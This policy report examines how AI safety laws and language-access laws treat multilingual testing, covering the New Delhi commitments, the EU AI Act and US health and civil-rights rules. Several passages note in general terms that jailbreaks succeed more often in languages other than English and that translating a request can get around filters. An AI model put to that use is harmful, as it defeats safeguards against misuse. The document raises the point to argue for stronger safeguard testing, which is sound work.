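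OpenAI has at times drawn on testers from many more language communities. In a voluntary report to the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, it said it had hired more than 100 outside red-teamers, people who try to make a model misbehave, before it released GPT-4o in 2024. They spoke 45 languages between them, according to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. However, a tester who speaks Yoruba may still do most of the testing in English. To compare GPT-4o's safety in the two languages, we would need to know how many attacks the testers tried in each and how many succeeded.

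Governments have also tested models in several languages without legally requiring developers to do so. Singapore's AI Safety Institute led the joint exercise described in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, with partners including Japan, Kenya, France, South Korea and the UK. The testers translated more than 6,000 prompts into ten languages. Of the five kinds of harm they tested, models were consistently weakest at resisting jailbreaks, especially outside English. A regulator could use a similar exercise to check developers' own results, but developers would have no obligation to fix any problems the regulator found.

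### The New Delhi commitments

The main international promise on multilingual testing comes from India's AI Impact Summit in February 2026. Earlier summits focused more on safety. *From Safety to Impact* (Ranjan, Bhandari and Bhatt, 2026) describes how the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park dealt with existential risks and the 2024 summit in Seoul produced voluntary company commitments. It describes the 2025 summit in Paris as giving more attention to public benefit and access to infrastructure. By the New Delhi summit, the emphasis had moved to adoption and development.

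The New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments have two parts. Companies first agree to produce evidence on how people use AI, so that governments can make better policy on jobs, skills and productivity, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit*. They also agree to work together on evaluating AI systems in different languages and cultures, including by developing tools and benchmarks for under-represented languages and regions, The Sunday Guardian reported.

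The signatories include Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta, along with the Indian developers Sarvam, BharatGen, Gnani and Soket AI, which make models for Indian languages, according to TelecomLive's *‘New Delhi Frontier AI’ pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence*. The two groups could help each other a good deal, since the American companies have the most capable models and the Indian developers know the languages well.

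But the promise is not binding. India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, called it "a set of voluntary commitments", as quoted by Asianet Newsable, and Fortune (2026) also described them as voluntary. The commitments are separate from the declaration governments endorsed at the same summit.

The second commitment, as reported, is also about building evaluations together, not testing every new model or reaching a certain score. A company that helped create a Telugu benchmark but never published its own results could reasonably claim to have met the commitment.

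It is also unclear how much of the work has to concern safety. Vaishnaw presented the commitment as a way to make AI work well for people in the Global South. Testing models' medical knowledge would serve that purpose, and so would testing whether they refuse to help with fraud, but companies may prefer the medical test because its results are less embarrassing. Even so, the pledge addresses languages more clearly than the Seoul commitments did.

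In July, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, cited the commitments in a brief on multilingual testing, which is one sign of follow-through. Other groups are building the sort of tools the pledge calls for. MLCommons, which develops shared AI benchmarks, has a safety test called AILuminate in English, French and Chinese, and plans to add Hindi, Tamil, Malay, Korean and Japanese. Neither the brief nor the benchmark shows that any signatory has changed how it tests its models before release.

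### The Forum's brief

The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) deals with the most dangerous uses of AI, those involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks and advanced cyber risks. It describes emerging industry practices, suggests principles and lists remaining work, but does not commit the Forum's members to any of it.

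The brief is still useful evidence because an industry body has little reason to exaggerate its members' shortcomings. The Forum acknowledges that developers do little safety training outside English and reports that public tests for advanced cyber and CBRN capabilities are especially concentrated in English.

The New Delhi commitments are mainly about serving more users well, while the Forum is worried about attackers. The Forum's advice includes testing the model and the finished product separately. When a safeguard fails in another language, the weakness could be in the model or in the filters the developer puts around it, and a test of the whole product wouldn't show which.

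The Forum also questions whether English tests come close to measuring a model's maximum dangerous capability. Some technical knowledge is mainly available in other languages, and a model may draw on it more fully when people ask in those languages. The Forum does not estimate how often this happens, but the possibility is a good reason to run at least some capability tests in languages other than English.

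A second problem is the baseline for comparison. Dangerous capability tests often measure "uplift", meaning how much better people do with the model than without it. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework uses uplift in its threshold for biological and chemical weapons, comparing a novice who has the model with one who has only the tools available in 2021. The framework does not specify the language of those tools.

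This choice could change the result. Suppose that in a harmless laboratory exercise testing similar skills, English speakers complete 50% of the steps with a web search and 60% with the model, an uplift of 10 percentage points. Speakers of another language, who find less online, complete 20% with a web search and 45% with the model. The model is worse in their language, yet the uplift is 25 points. That figure would exaggerate the danger from people who can read English or translate English pages, because they could have reached 50% without the model. The Forum recommends building separate baselines for each language, which would at least show how large the difference is.

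Risk can depend on the local setting as well as the language. The Forum points out that the same answer may pose little risk in one country but be dangerous in another that has weak controls on biological materials. Two models with identical unsafe-response rates could therefore pose different levels of danger, and a parity rule based on those rates would not detect the difference.

The Forum proposes dividing languages into tiers, with a minimum level of safety for those in the lowest tier. It also warns that translating dangerous test questions makes leaks more likely. These suggestions could eventually shape an industry standard, but the Forum lists common disclosure rules as future work, so companies that follow its advice may still report their results in ways that are hard to compare.

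### California's law and the difference between testing and passing

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) applies to OpenAI's most capable models, and OpenAI wrote its governance framework to serve as the safety framework the act calls for. The framework explains how the company identifies catastrophic risks, assesses them and decides whether they are acceptable. OpenAI also records the results in a report for each model, which the act calls a transparency report, and has a process for reporting critical safety incidents to the authorities. Anthropic addresses the act in a compliance document separate from its scaling policy.

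None of these procedures has a language requirement. OpenAI chooses its own evaluations and makes what it calls a "holistic judgment" about whether a model has crossed a threshold. Its reading of the law may differ from the text, but the company has good reason to include any testing duty in the document it uses to show compliance. A company could also voluntarily promise in such a framework to test in more languages. That promise would probably carry more weight than one in a purely internal policy, since regulators have a reason to read the framework.

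OpenAI's framework does not mention New York's RAISE Act, South Korea's AI Basic Act or China's standards for generative AI, so it does not show what they require. An important question about any provision on languages, in these or any other AI safety laws, is whether it requires developers to run a test or to pass one.

Suppose a law requires developers to test their safeguards in Swahili but sets no pass mark. A developer that finds its model gives harmful answers to one in seven dangerous requests about biology has still complied. But if the developer is OpenAI, it has also promised not to release a model whose remaining risks are unacceptable, so it has to fix the problem or explain why other protections, such as monitoring users, are enough. A duty to test can therefore improve safeguards against the most severe risks, because the company's own framework requires it to respond to the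 results. However, OpenAI still decides which risks are acceptable, and it can change the framework.

Now suppose the same test finds that the model often gives Swahili speakers false information about medicines. This is a serious problem for the people who rely on the model, but it is well below the thresholds in the company frameworks. The developer could run the test, keep the results and release the model anyway. For harms of this kind, a law meant to make answers in Swahili safer would have to set the required result itself or put pressure on the developer in some other way.

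## What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) goes further than the company frameworks because it makes some tests a legal condition of selling an AI product in the EU. But it does not require equal performance across languages, and its main rules on testing and accuracy do not mention languages. Any duty to test in Swedish or Maltese would have to come from general phrases such as "appropriate" accuracy or "sufficiently representative" data. For products that help make sensitive decisions, such as whom to hire, those phrases probably require tests in each language the product is meant for. For the large models behind chatbots, the Act's general wording supports such a duty mainly for safeguards against catastrophic misuse.

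### Two sets of rules and their dates

The Act treats finished products, which it calls AI systems, separately from the general-purpose models that companies build them on. A system is high-risk if its maker intends it for a listed sensitive use, such as choosing job applicants or marking exams. It can also be high-risk if it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device or a lift.

Answering a question about a child's fever does not make a general chatbot high-risk, because its maker did not intend it as a medical product. The high-risk rules therefore do not cover most of the everyday errors that chatbots make in languages other than English.

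In July 2026 the EU postponed these rules through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (the Digital Omnibus on AI). Technical standards and the national authorities that will enforce the rules were behind schedule. The regulation changed many parts of the Act but did not add a requirement about performance in different languages.

| Rules for | Original start | Start after the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
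| High-risk uses, such as recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The rules on general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The institute is a non-profit that works on risks from AI.

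Many high-risk systems will be exempt from the new rules for longer. If a company first sells a recruitment tool in November 2027, it can keep selling it to new customers without meeting the requirements until it significantly changes the design. Tools meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. Adding a language might well count as a significant change, since the tool would then be used to assess people it was not designed for, but the regulation does not settle this.

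### A recruitment tool for Finnish and Swedish speakers

Suppose a company sells employers in Finland a tool that reads job applications and recommends whom to interview. It accepts applications in Finnish and Swedish, the country's two national languages. About one person in 20 there speaks Swedish as a first language. Under the Act, the company is the provider and each employer is a deployer. Four articles of the amended Act, which the European Commission publishes online, matter most here.

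Article 9 requires the provider to look for foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and to reduce them as far as technically feasible. Before selling the tool, the provider must also test it against measures and "probabilistic thresholds" set in advance. For example, the tool might have to recommend at least 85% of the applicants whom experienced recruiters consider qualified. The provider chooses the measure and the threshold, but they must suit the tool's intended purpose.

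For example, the test might include 400 qualified applicants, 380 who applied in Finnish and 20 in Swedish. If the tool recommends 342 of the Finnish-language applicants (90%) and 14 of the Swedish-language ones (70%), it recommends 89% overall and passes.

Whether this is good enough depends partly on what "consistently" means in Article 9, which requires testing to ensure that high-risk systems "perform consistently for their intended purpose". The purpose here is to assess applicants in both languages, so a tool that overlooks 10% of qualified people in one language and 30% in the other seems to fall short. The provider could reply that "consistently" only means giving the same application the same result each time, or working as well next year as it does now, but Article 15 separately requires consistent accuracy throughout a system's life, so Article 9 would then add little. The broader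 reading, which covers differences between languages, is more convincing, but it doesn't specify how large a gap is acceptable.

Article 10 requires training and testing data to be "sufficiently representative" and to have suitable statistical properties for the groups of people the system will assess. The 400 applicants in the example match the population well, with 5% applying in Swedish, but those 20 people are too few for a reliable test. The tool's true success rate in Swedish could plausibly be anywhere from about 48% to 85%, so the provider cannot tell a serious fault from chance. Article 10 also requires providers to identify gaps in their data that prevent compliance and to work out how to fill them. A sensible provider would collect many more Swedish applications than a proportional sample would contain.

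The data must also reflect the geographical and contextual setting as far as the purpose requires, so it matters where the applications come from. A Swedish speaker in Helsinki might write that she is a *merkonom*, the holder of a Finnish vocational qualification in business, and a tool trained on applications from Sweden might not recognise the term. Translating Finnish-language applications into Swedish would solve that problem, but the translations may not read like what a Swedish speaker would write. This clause supports locally written test material more strongly than anything in the company frameworks does.

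Article 13 requires the provider to tell the employer, among other things, how the tool performs for specific groups of people, but only "when appropriate". A provider that wanted to hide its Swedish results might rely on those words.

The provider must also state the accuracy the employer can expect, along with "any known and foreseeable circumstances" that may affect it. A known drop in accuracy for applications in Swedish is such a circumstance. This duty is harder to avoid because it isn't qualified by "when appropriate". Under Annex IV, the provider must also record accuracy for specific groups in its technical documentation. Authorities can ask for this documentation, but applicants and the public have no general right to see it. The Act therefore seems to require a form of disclosure by language, but only to customers and regulators.

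Article 15 requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy, which the provider must declare in the instructions, but the Act sets no figure. If the provider improved the tool until it found 86% of qualified Swedish speakers, and it still found 90% of qualified Finnish speakers, both results would pass the 85% threshold and the remaining gap would probably be lawful. In practice, this is closer to a minimum standard than a requirement of equal performance, and the provider largely sets that minimum.

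Article 15 also requires robustness, which Nolte, Rateike and Finck interpret in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) as resilience against disruptions to performance. Applications in Swedish are ordinary input for this tool, so its performance on them is mainly a matter of accuracy. It would be more of a robustness problem if the tool were meant only for Finnish and some applicants wrote in Swedish anyway.

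The Act does not require a provider to offer its product in any particular language, so the provider could greatly reduce its testing by dropping Swedish from the tool's intended purpose and telling employers to read Swedish applications themselves. Swedish speakers might be better off with a human reader than with a bad tool, or they might wait longer for an answer and lose the job to someone whose application was processed in seconds.

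Enforcement also depends heavily on the provider. For recruitment tools, the provider normally assesses its own compliance, with no outside inspection. Authorities can investigate later, and national bodies that enforce non-discrimination law can obtain the provider's documents through those authorities. An equality body that saw figures of 90% and 70% would have reason to ask questions, but if the provider had calculated only the overall 89%, the body would first have to notice that the breakdown was missing.

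Technical standards could settle many of these uncertainties. The EU has asked its standards organisations to turn the Act's general requirements into detailed ones, and a company that follows an approved standard can presume that it complies with the law. Davenport (2025), who leads one of the working groups, described the rules on data in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act*. His presentation repeats the phrase "sufficiently representative", which a standard would need to define precisely. A single sentence could settle much of this, for example one requiring providers to test a system separately in each language it is intended for. The Commission could instead include that sentence in the guidelines it must publish on applying these articles. If neither document covers languages, a provider could follow the standard fully, test only overall performance, and have a strong defence.

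### The language of the paperwork

The Act is much more specific about the language of documents. Providers must give authorities information in an official EU language that those authorities can easily understand. They must also translate a product's declaration of compliance with the Act for authorities in each country where they sell the product. According to Recital 72, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, instructions for use should be in a language that the people using the system can easily understand.

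These rules do not ensure that a product works well in any particular language. The Finnish provider could supply clear Swedish instructions for a tool that cannot read Swedish applications properly. It could also sell a tool that works well in both languages with instructions that an employer cannot follow. A company that reports "full support for Swedish" may mean only the menus and the manual, so a regulator should also ask for test results.

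A sceptic could argue from this contrast that the Act deliberately leaves out performance by language. Lawmakers clearly considered languages when they wrote the rules on documents, and the Digital Services Act, which requires large online platforms to report some content moderation figures by language, shows that they can write such a rule. This argument has some force against reading a parity mandate into the Act, but less against a duty to test. The Act's accuracy rules don't list accents or skin colours either, yet a provider could hardly ignore skin colour when testing a facial recognition system. Under the Act, these details depend on the system's intended purpose, which for the Finnish tool includes use in Swedish.

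### What model developers must disclose

The Finnish company probably did not build its own language model. If it built the tool on a model from OpenAI or Mistral, it needs to know how well that model understands Swedish. Article 53 requires developers of general-purpose models to give companies that build on them enough information to understand the models' capabilities and limitations and to meet their own duties under the Act. A developer that knows its model is poor at Swedish should say so. But the article does not require developers to find out, so one that never tests its model in Swedish has nothing to disclose.

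Developers must also document how they tested the model and the results, and give this to the authorities on request. Those that release their models openly under a free licence do not have to provide either kind of documentation, unless the model is among the most capable. This exemption covers many of the small models that people can run on their own devices, including some that do badly in low-resource languages.

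The Act leaves much of the detail to the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which independent experts drafted. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. It is voluntary, and developers can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Developers that do not sign must still meet the Act's requirements and show the Commission how they do so.

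The transparency rules mention languages only in connection with training data. The transparency chapter includes a documentation form on which developers describe the general characteristics of their data, including its languages. Developers must also publish a summary of their training content, and the Commission's template for this summary covers linguistic characteristics. Neither the form nor the template covers safety results in each language.

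Knowing which languages a model was trained on is useful, but it is a poor substitute for testing, since models are not always safer in languages with more text online. According to the European Commission, its guidelines for model developers deal mainly with who counts as a provider, for example when one company modifies another's model, so they do not fill this gap either.

### Systemic risk and the Code's testing rules

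Article 55 adds duties for developers of models with systemic risk, which means large-scale risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models. Developers must test these models with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial tests, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks "at Union level". The EU has 24 official languages, so testing in only one of them would be an odd way to assess risk across the Union.

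However, the definition of systemic risk leaves out most of the harm that wrong answers cause ordinary users, because a systemic risk has to come from a model's high-impact capabilities. When a model gives wrong advice about medicines in Maltese, the error comes from a missing capability. Errors on a huge scale might affect public health enough to qualify, but a developer could reasonably argue that this part of the Act targets other dangers, such as weapons and large cyberattacks.

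The experts who led the drafting of the Code's *Safety & Security Chapter* expected these duties to apply to only about five to 15 developers. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers the chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects leading developers to test their models. The chapter's testing rules do not mention languages, but several could imply tests in languages other than English.

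Measure 3.2 sets out the general duty to evaluate models. Developers must use methods that suit the model and the risk, and must include some open-ended testing to look for unexpected behaviour. They must also test in the relevant "modalities", but this term refers to forms such as text, images and sound, not languages. A curious tester would try a few other languages during open-ended testing, but a developer could comply without doing so.

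Appendix 3.1 is more promising because it requires external validity: test results should be a reasonable guide to how the model behaves outside the test. METR (2025), a group that evaluates AI models, includes the same standard in a framework document that marks the parts derived from the Code. In the study by Choi and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 did much worse in Arabic than in English, so the English result was a bad guide to the model as a whole, even allowing for the different attacks in each set. A developer could try to satisfy the requirement by stating that its results apply only to English. That would be honest, but it would leave the risk in Arabic unassessed.

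Appendix 3.2 concerns how hard testers must try to bring out what a model can do. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), tests must match both the abilities of people who might misuse the model and the developer's expected context of use. Someone planning an attack can translate a request in seconds, so testers who test only in English are making less effort than even an unskilled attacker might. If the developer sells the model in Poland, the expected context also includes Polish.

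The examples in Appendix 3.2, such as giving the model more computing time, adding software tools or training it further, suggest that the drafters were not thinking mainly of languages. But the list also includes prompt engineering (wording requests carefully), and changing the language of a request is a simple form of that. For dangerous capabilities, a developer could still argue that testing in English already shows the most the model can do. This is often true, though the Frontier Model Forum has warned that some technical knowledge is mainly available in other languages.

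Measure 5.1 and Appendix 3.3 provide the strongest support for multilingual testing. Measure 5.1 requires safeguards to be robust under adversarial pressure, such as jailbreak attempts. Appendix 3.3 requires developers to test whether the safeguards hold up, and to test more thoroughly the more they rely on them. Suppose a developer admits that its model could help make a biological weapon but considers the risk acceptable only because a filter blocks such requests. If the developer tested the filter only in English, it would have ignored a well-known way around it, which is to make the request in another language.

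This reasoning also applies to languages that are not official in the EU, since an attacker in Paris can write in Swahili or Javanese. For catastrophic misuse, a weakness in a language few Europeans speak could matter more than a small gap in Danish.

Some of the Code's opening principles support this broad reading. Signatories accept that they should interpret the chapter in light of its purpose of assessing and reducing systemic risks, and that they will often need to use at least the state of the art. Testing only in English is getting harder to defend, because Anthropic already tests its main safeguards in seven languages and government institutes have run joint tests in ten.

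But other principles help the developer. Scrutiny should be proportionate to the risk, which could justify a quick check in 20 languages instead of a full study in each. A standard based on the state of the art also cannot require much more than the best companies already do. The state of the art is not very advanced for the most dangerous subjects, where the Forum found that public tests are concentrated in English.

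Even the broad reading would not produce language parity. Each developer sets its own criteria for acceptable risk and explains them in a safety framework, which it sends to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. If a developer accepts a 3% failure rate, and its filter fails 0.5% of the time in English and 2.5% in Greek, it has no reason under the Code to close the gap. The AI Office could challenge the 3% threshold. It could also ask a developer that has no figure for Greek why it has none, which may be the simplest way to get companies to test more languages under the present rules.

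### The EU Charter

The Charter of Fundamental Rights has the same legal force as the EU's treaties. Article 21 prohibits discrimination on grounds that include language and membership of a national minority, and Article 22 requires the EU to respect linguistic diversity. It is unclear whether these articles are enough to turn the AI Act's vague wording into a firmer duty.

The Act probably helps with the recruitment tool, because Article 10 requires providers to look for biases that could lead to discrimination prohibited by EU law. This might not be enough to protect Swedish speakers, because the EU's main directives on equality at work cover grounds such as sex, ethnic origin, religion and age, but not language. Article 21 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights does cover language, but the Charter binds EU institutions, and member states when they apply EU law. Its force against private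 companies is less certain. In the 2018 *Egenberger* case, the EU's Court of Justice let a job applicant rely on Article 21 against a private employer, but that case was about religion.

The same sentence in Article 10 also requires the provider to deal with biases likely to have "a negative impact on fundamental rights". A product can have such an impact whether or not the Charter binds the company that made it. A tool that overlooks qualified people because they applied in Swedish fits that description well. The employer has a separate reason to care, because Finland's Non-Discrimination Act prohibits discrimination based on language.

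The Charter therefore strengthens the case for testing each language and correcting serious gaps, but it does not set a maximum acceptable gap. Equality law also usually allows a difference in treatment if there is a legitimate reason for it and the difference is no larger than necessary. A provider could say that it had too few Swedish applications to improve performance in that language, and a court would want to know how hard it had tried to get more.

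The effect on general-purpose models is weaker, because Article 55 deals with systemic risks, not equal service. The Charter does bind the AI Office, which would find it awkward to accept safeguards that a developer had checked in only one EU language. But a duty to respect linguistic diversity leaves an institution a lot of room to decide how. The Code of Practice itself is officially available only in English. The Future of Life Institute offers AI translations on its website and asks readers to report mistakes.

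## What language-access laws require of AI systems

Language-access laws deal with languages much more directly than the EU AI Act does. They exist so that people can use a court, a tax office or a hospital in a language they understand. The duty nearly always falls on whoever runs the service, usually a public body or an organisation that takes public money. A few laws also bind private sellers. A company that only supplies the model behind a service, as OpenAI or Anthropic often does, rarely has any duty to the public under these laws.

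Language-access laws also protect people who need a service, not the potential victims of people who misuse it. A Hmong-speaking patient may have a right to accurate answers about medicines, but these laws give nobody a right to a model that refuses to help with fraud in Hmong. The laws can therefore support requiring tests of reliability, but hardly any tests of safeguards against misuse.

### Title VI and national origin

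About 28.5 million people in the United States had limited English in 2024, according to KFF's *Overview of Health Coverage and Care for Individuals with Limited English Proficiency* (2026). The main federal law that protects them, Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, bans discrimination based on race, colour or national origin in any programme that receives federal financial assistance. It does not mention language, so their protection depends largely on how closely courts connect language with national origin.

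In *Lau v. Nichols* (1974), the Supreme Court sided with Chinese-speaking pupils in San Francisco whose schools taught them only in English. The schools had not set out to harm them, but the Court accepted that a policy can discriminate through its effects even if it treats everyone the same, which lawyers call disparate impact. But in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), a case about Alabama's English-only driving test, the Court held that Title VI itself bans only intentional discrimination. Private citizens could no longer sue over disparate impact under Title VI, though federal agencies could still enforce their own regulations against it.

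The agencies have now largely stopped relying on disparate impact under Title VI. The Attorney General told them to stop in the Department of Justice's *Implementation of Executive Order No. 14,224* (2025). The Justice Department made this a formal rule for the organisations it funds in December 2025 (Federal Register, 2025), and the Department of Health and Human Services did the same in July 2026.

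Suppose a county benefits office uses a chatbot that answers 95% of questions correctly in English and 70% in Vietnamese. Under the old approach, an agency could have opened a case over that gap. Now it would have to show that the office meant to disadvantage people of Vietnamese origin. HHS will still consider statistical disparities alongside other evidence of intent, but an office can know about a gap without intending it. The change also makes testing less attractive, because an office that never tests its chatbot in Vietnamese has no results that an investigator could use as evidence.

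Title VI still has some force. The Department of Justice accepts that language can serve as a cover for discrimination by national origin, though it considers such cases rare. It cites *Moua v. City of Chico* (2004), in which Hmong crime victims complained that the police had not given them interpreters. A federal court in California found no constitutional violation because there was no evidence that the police had singled out one language group. A case over a bad Hmong chatbot would be even harder to win, since the organisation could point out that it had tried to provide a service in Hmong.

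### From Order 13166 to Order 14224

Executive Order 13166, which President Clinton signed in 2000, required federal agencies to make their own services accessible to people with limited English and to write guidance for the organisations they fund. President Trump revoked it in March 2025 through Executive Order 14224, which made English the official language of the United States.

Federal agencies have since withdrawn much of the guidance. The Justice Department withdrew its 2002 version in its *Notice of Rescission of Guidance to Federal Financial Assistance Recipients* (2025). The Department of Homeland Security withdrew its own in July 2026, according to AILA's *DHS Notice of Rescission of 2011 Limited English Proficiency Guidance* (2026). The Homeland Security guidance had told organisations to weigh how many people needed help, how often they used the service, how important it was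 and what resources were available. These factors were a sensible basis for planning interpreting, but they did not test how well a service performed.

Funding recipients still have to obey Title VI. The National Health Law Program's *Language Access is Mission Critical… and Still the Law* argues that the new order and the memo apply only to federal agencies and do not change recipients' duties. The Justice Department also warned recipients in its 2025 notice that denying language assistance can sometimes be evidence of discrimination. But it is now harder for recipients to know how much assistance is enough. The Justice Department promised new draft guidance within 180 days of July 2025, but Dynamic Language's *DHS rescinded its Title VI language access guidance* reports that Homeland Security was still waiting for it a year later.

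In the same memo, the Department of Justice encouraged agencies to consider "responsible use of artificial intelligence and machine translation" to save money. It asked for accurate translation of mission-critical services but did not explain how agencies should check accuracy. The government is also removing much of the guidance on how to serve the people who will depend on AI translation.

At least 32 county courts in California used machine translation at counters and self-help centres at various times between about 2020 and 2026, according to comments that CRLA (2026), a legal aid group, sent to the state's Judicial Council. The program produced messages such as "Sting the judge to reduce a fever" and turned DUI, a drink-driving charge, into IUD, a contraceptive device. Advocates want the courts to suspend automated translation (LAFLA, *Advocates call on CA Judicial Council to suspend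 automated translations*, 2026). They are campaigning on the issue and have not published an error rate, but a speaker of the language could have caught mistakes this crude by checking a few dozen common phrases. The National Center for State Courts advises courts to evaluate their translation tools regularly.

A U.S. Senate bill, the *Language Access for All Act of 2026*, would put the old duties into law by requiring federal agencies to provide meaningful access. It would also stop agencies from fully replacing qualified translators and interpreters with AI, according to PoliLingua, a translation company. The bill would not set a standard for AI.

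### The health rule

Health care has a firmer rule, Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act. According to the National Health Law Program, it covers health programmes that receive federal money, the federal government's own health programmes and the insurance marketplaces the act created. HHS set out the details in *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs and Activities* (2024).

The rule *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency*, published in the eCFR, requires hospitals and other covered organisations to take "reasonable steps" to give each person with limited English meaningful access. Language help must be free, accurate and timely. A qualified human translator must review any machine translation if the text is critical to a patient's rights, benefits or access to care, if accuracy is essential, or if the original contains complex or technical language.

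This text was still in force in July 2026. A federal court struck down only the gender-identity parts of the 2024 rule in October 2025, and HHS confirmed in June 2026 that it would keep enforcing the protections against national-origin discrimination. According to LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations*, the end of disparate impact under Title VI does not directly change Section 1557. But it may weaken the rule indirectly, because Section 1557 borrows its ban on national-origin discrimination from Title VI. A hospital could argue that Section 1557 therefore also covers only intentional discrimination, and that HHS had no power to demand more.

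The rule does not require equal results across languages. It is closer to a minimum standard, since care must be accessible and language help accurate, but HHS never set a figure for accuracy. Human review also differs from testing, because a translator who checks a leaflet can correct its mistakes, which protects patients better than knowing that the software gets 5% of sentences wrong. But a translator cannot check thousands of live chatbot answers before patients read them.

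The SPEAK Act gave HHS until February 2027 to publish guidance on language access in telehealth, according to BIG Language Solutions' *Two Bills, One Direction*. HHS could use that guidance to explain what hospitals should do about chatbots.

### State laws

Thirteen states and the District of Columbia had language-access policies covering several agencies by November 2025, according to the Migration Policy Institute's *New Frameworks for Language Access*. Some state and local policies ban or regulate machine translation. By contrast, a bill in the Wisconsin Legislature would allow AI translation tools in place of appointed interpreters.

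California's AB 3030, which took effect in 2025, regulates AI messages to patients. If a hospital or clinic uses generative AI to write to a patient about their health, it must include a notice that AI produced the message and explain how to reach a human. The notice must stay visible throughout an online chat. These requirements don't apply if a licensed health professional has read and reviewed the message, or if the message is about appointments or bills.

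AB 3030 does not require the hospital to test the AI in any language. The warning it requires is of little use to a patient who cannot read it, but the law does not specify the warning's language. Any duty to provide it in Hmong would have to come from Section 1557 or another language-access law.

### Canada, Quebec, Wales and South Africa

Some other countries come closer to requiring equality between languages, usually because they have more than one official language. All the laws below are still in force.

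| Law | Who owes the duty | What must be equal | Could it require safety tests? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's Official Languages Act | Federal institutions | Services in English and French | Yes, on a fairly natural reading |
| Quebec's Charter of the French Language | Public bodies and businesses | Software in French and other languages | Perhaps, but a weak case |
| Welsh language standards | Mainly public bodies | Treatment of Welsh and English | Yes, for services such as websites and apps |
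| South Africa's constitution and equality law | Government and, for discrimination, private companies | Equitable treatment of official languages | Perhaps, after a discrimination claim |

The Canadian law sets the strongest standard of equality. In *DesRochers v. Canada* (2009), the Supreme Court of Canada held that English and French speakers are entitled to services of equal quality, and that identical content may not be enough if their needs differ. A federal tax chatbot that was right 94% of the time in English and 80% in French would be hard to defend. The department would also need to test the chatbot on questions that French-speaking taxpayers actually ask, not just translated English ones. The duty still applies when a contractor provides the service on the department's behalf.

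But English and French are among the languages that AI models handle best. The act does nothing comparable for speakers of Punjabi or Inuktitut, who may face larger performance gaps.

Quebec's Charter of the French Language is unusual because it can apply directly to software companies. A company may offer software in other languages only if a French version is also available, with at least equivalent technical characteristics and, apart from some differences in price, no less favourable terms. A consumer could argue that a chatbot with weaker safeguards or more medical errors in French is not equivalent. However, lawmakers wrote this rule for programs with separate language versions, such as an English and a French word processor. A chatbot is the same program in both languages, so its developer could reply that the technical characteristics are identical. The charter also gives consumers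 a right to service in French, but this does not clearly guarantee a certain level of accuracy.

In Wales, an independent commissioner tells each organisation which of the Welsh language standards it must meet. The standards for councils require websites and apps to work fully in Welsh and to treat Welsh no less favourably than English. A council chatbot that answers questions about housing benefit sensibly in English but gives muddled answers in Welsh does not work fully in Welsh, and the council could hardly know this without testing it. The same duties apply when a company runs the service for the council.

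Far less text is available online in Welsh than in French, so this rule could be harder to satisfy in Welsh. A council that cannot find a good enough Welsh chatbot may decide not to offer a chatbot in either language. That would treat both languages equally, but it would take a useful service away from English speakers without helping Welsh speakers.

South Africa's constitution requires that the country's 12 official languages, including South African Sign Language, enjoy "parity of esteem" and equitable treatment. But the government may consider cost and practicality when it chooses which languages to use, and under the Use of Official Languages Act of 2012 a national department can use as few as three. A department could probably offer a chatbot in isiZulu, English and Afrikaans but not Xitsonga.

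South Africa's Promotion of Equality and Prevention of Unfair Discrimination Act of 2000 binds private companies as well as the state, and it covers indirect discrimination based on language. If a bank's chatbot regularly gave isiZulu speakers worse information about loans, a customer could bring a claim without proving that the bank intended it. The bank could argue that the difference was fair, for example by using test results to show that it had taken reasonable steps to reduce it. A claim against the developer would be harder if the bank had chosen the model and designed the service.

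### A hospital chatbot in Spanish and Hmong

Suppose a hospital in Fresno, California, which has a large Hmong community, offers patients a chatbot that answers questions about medicines and aftercare. A software vendor built it on a large developer's general-purpose model. The hospital takes Medicare payments, so Section 1557 applies to it.

Before launch, bilingual nurses test the chatbot on 200 common questions in each language. It answers 188 accurately and completely in English (94%), 182 in Spanish (91%) and 130 in Hmong (65%).

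The Spanish gap is probably not a legal problem, since the rule does not require equal results. The Hmong result is much more serious because more than a third of the chatbot's answers are wrong or incomplete, which is hard to reconcile with a duty to provide accurate help. HHS's rule also directs officials to give substantial weight to a communication's importance, so a mistake about a dose of blood thinner matters more than one about parking.

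The hospital's obligations may depend on how the software works. If the chatbot writes an answer in English and then translates it, this is machine translation of critical text, and a qualified human must review it. If the model writes directly in Hmong, there is no original text to translate, so the review requirement does not clearly apply. Mondaq's *AI in Healthcare Translation and Interpretive Services* similarly finds that the rules neither clearly include nor clearly exclude AI translation. A cautious hospital would treat both designs alike, because the patient could see the same words and faces the same risk in both cases.

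In one workable design, doctors write 150 standard answers and a qualified translator checks the Hmong versions once. The chatbot only chooses among these answers and passes any question they don't cover to a human interpreter. The hospital would still need to test whether the chatbot chooses correctly, because even a perfectly translated answer is dangerous if it is about the wrong medicine.

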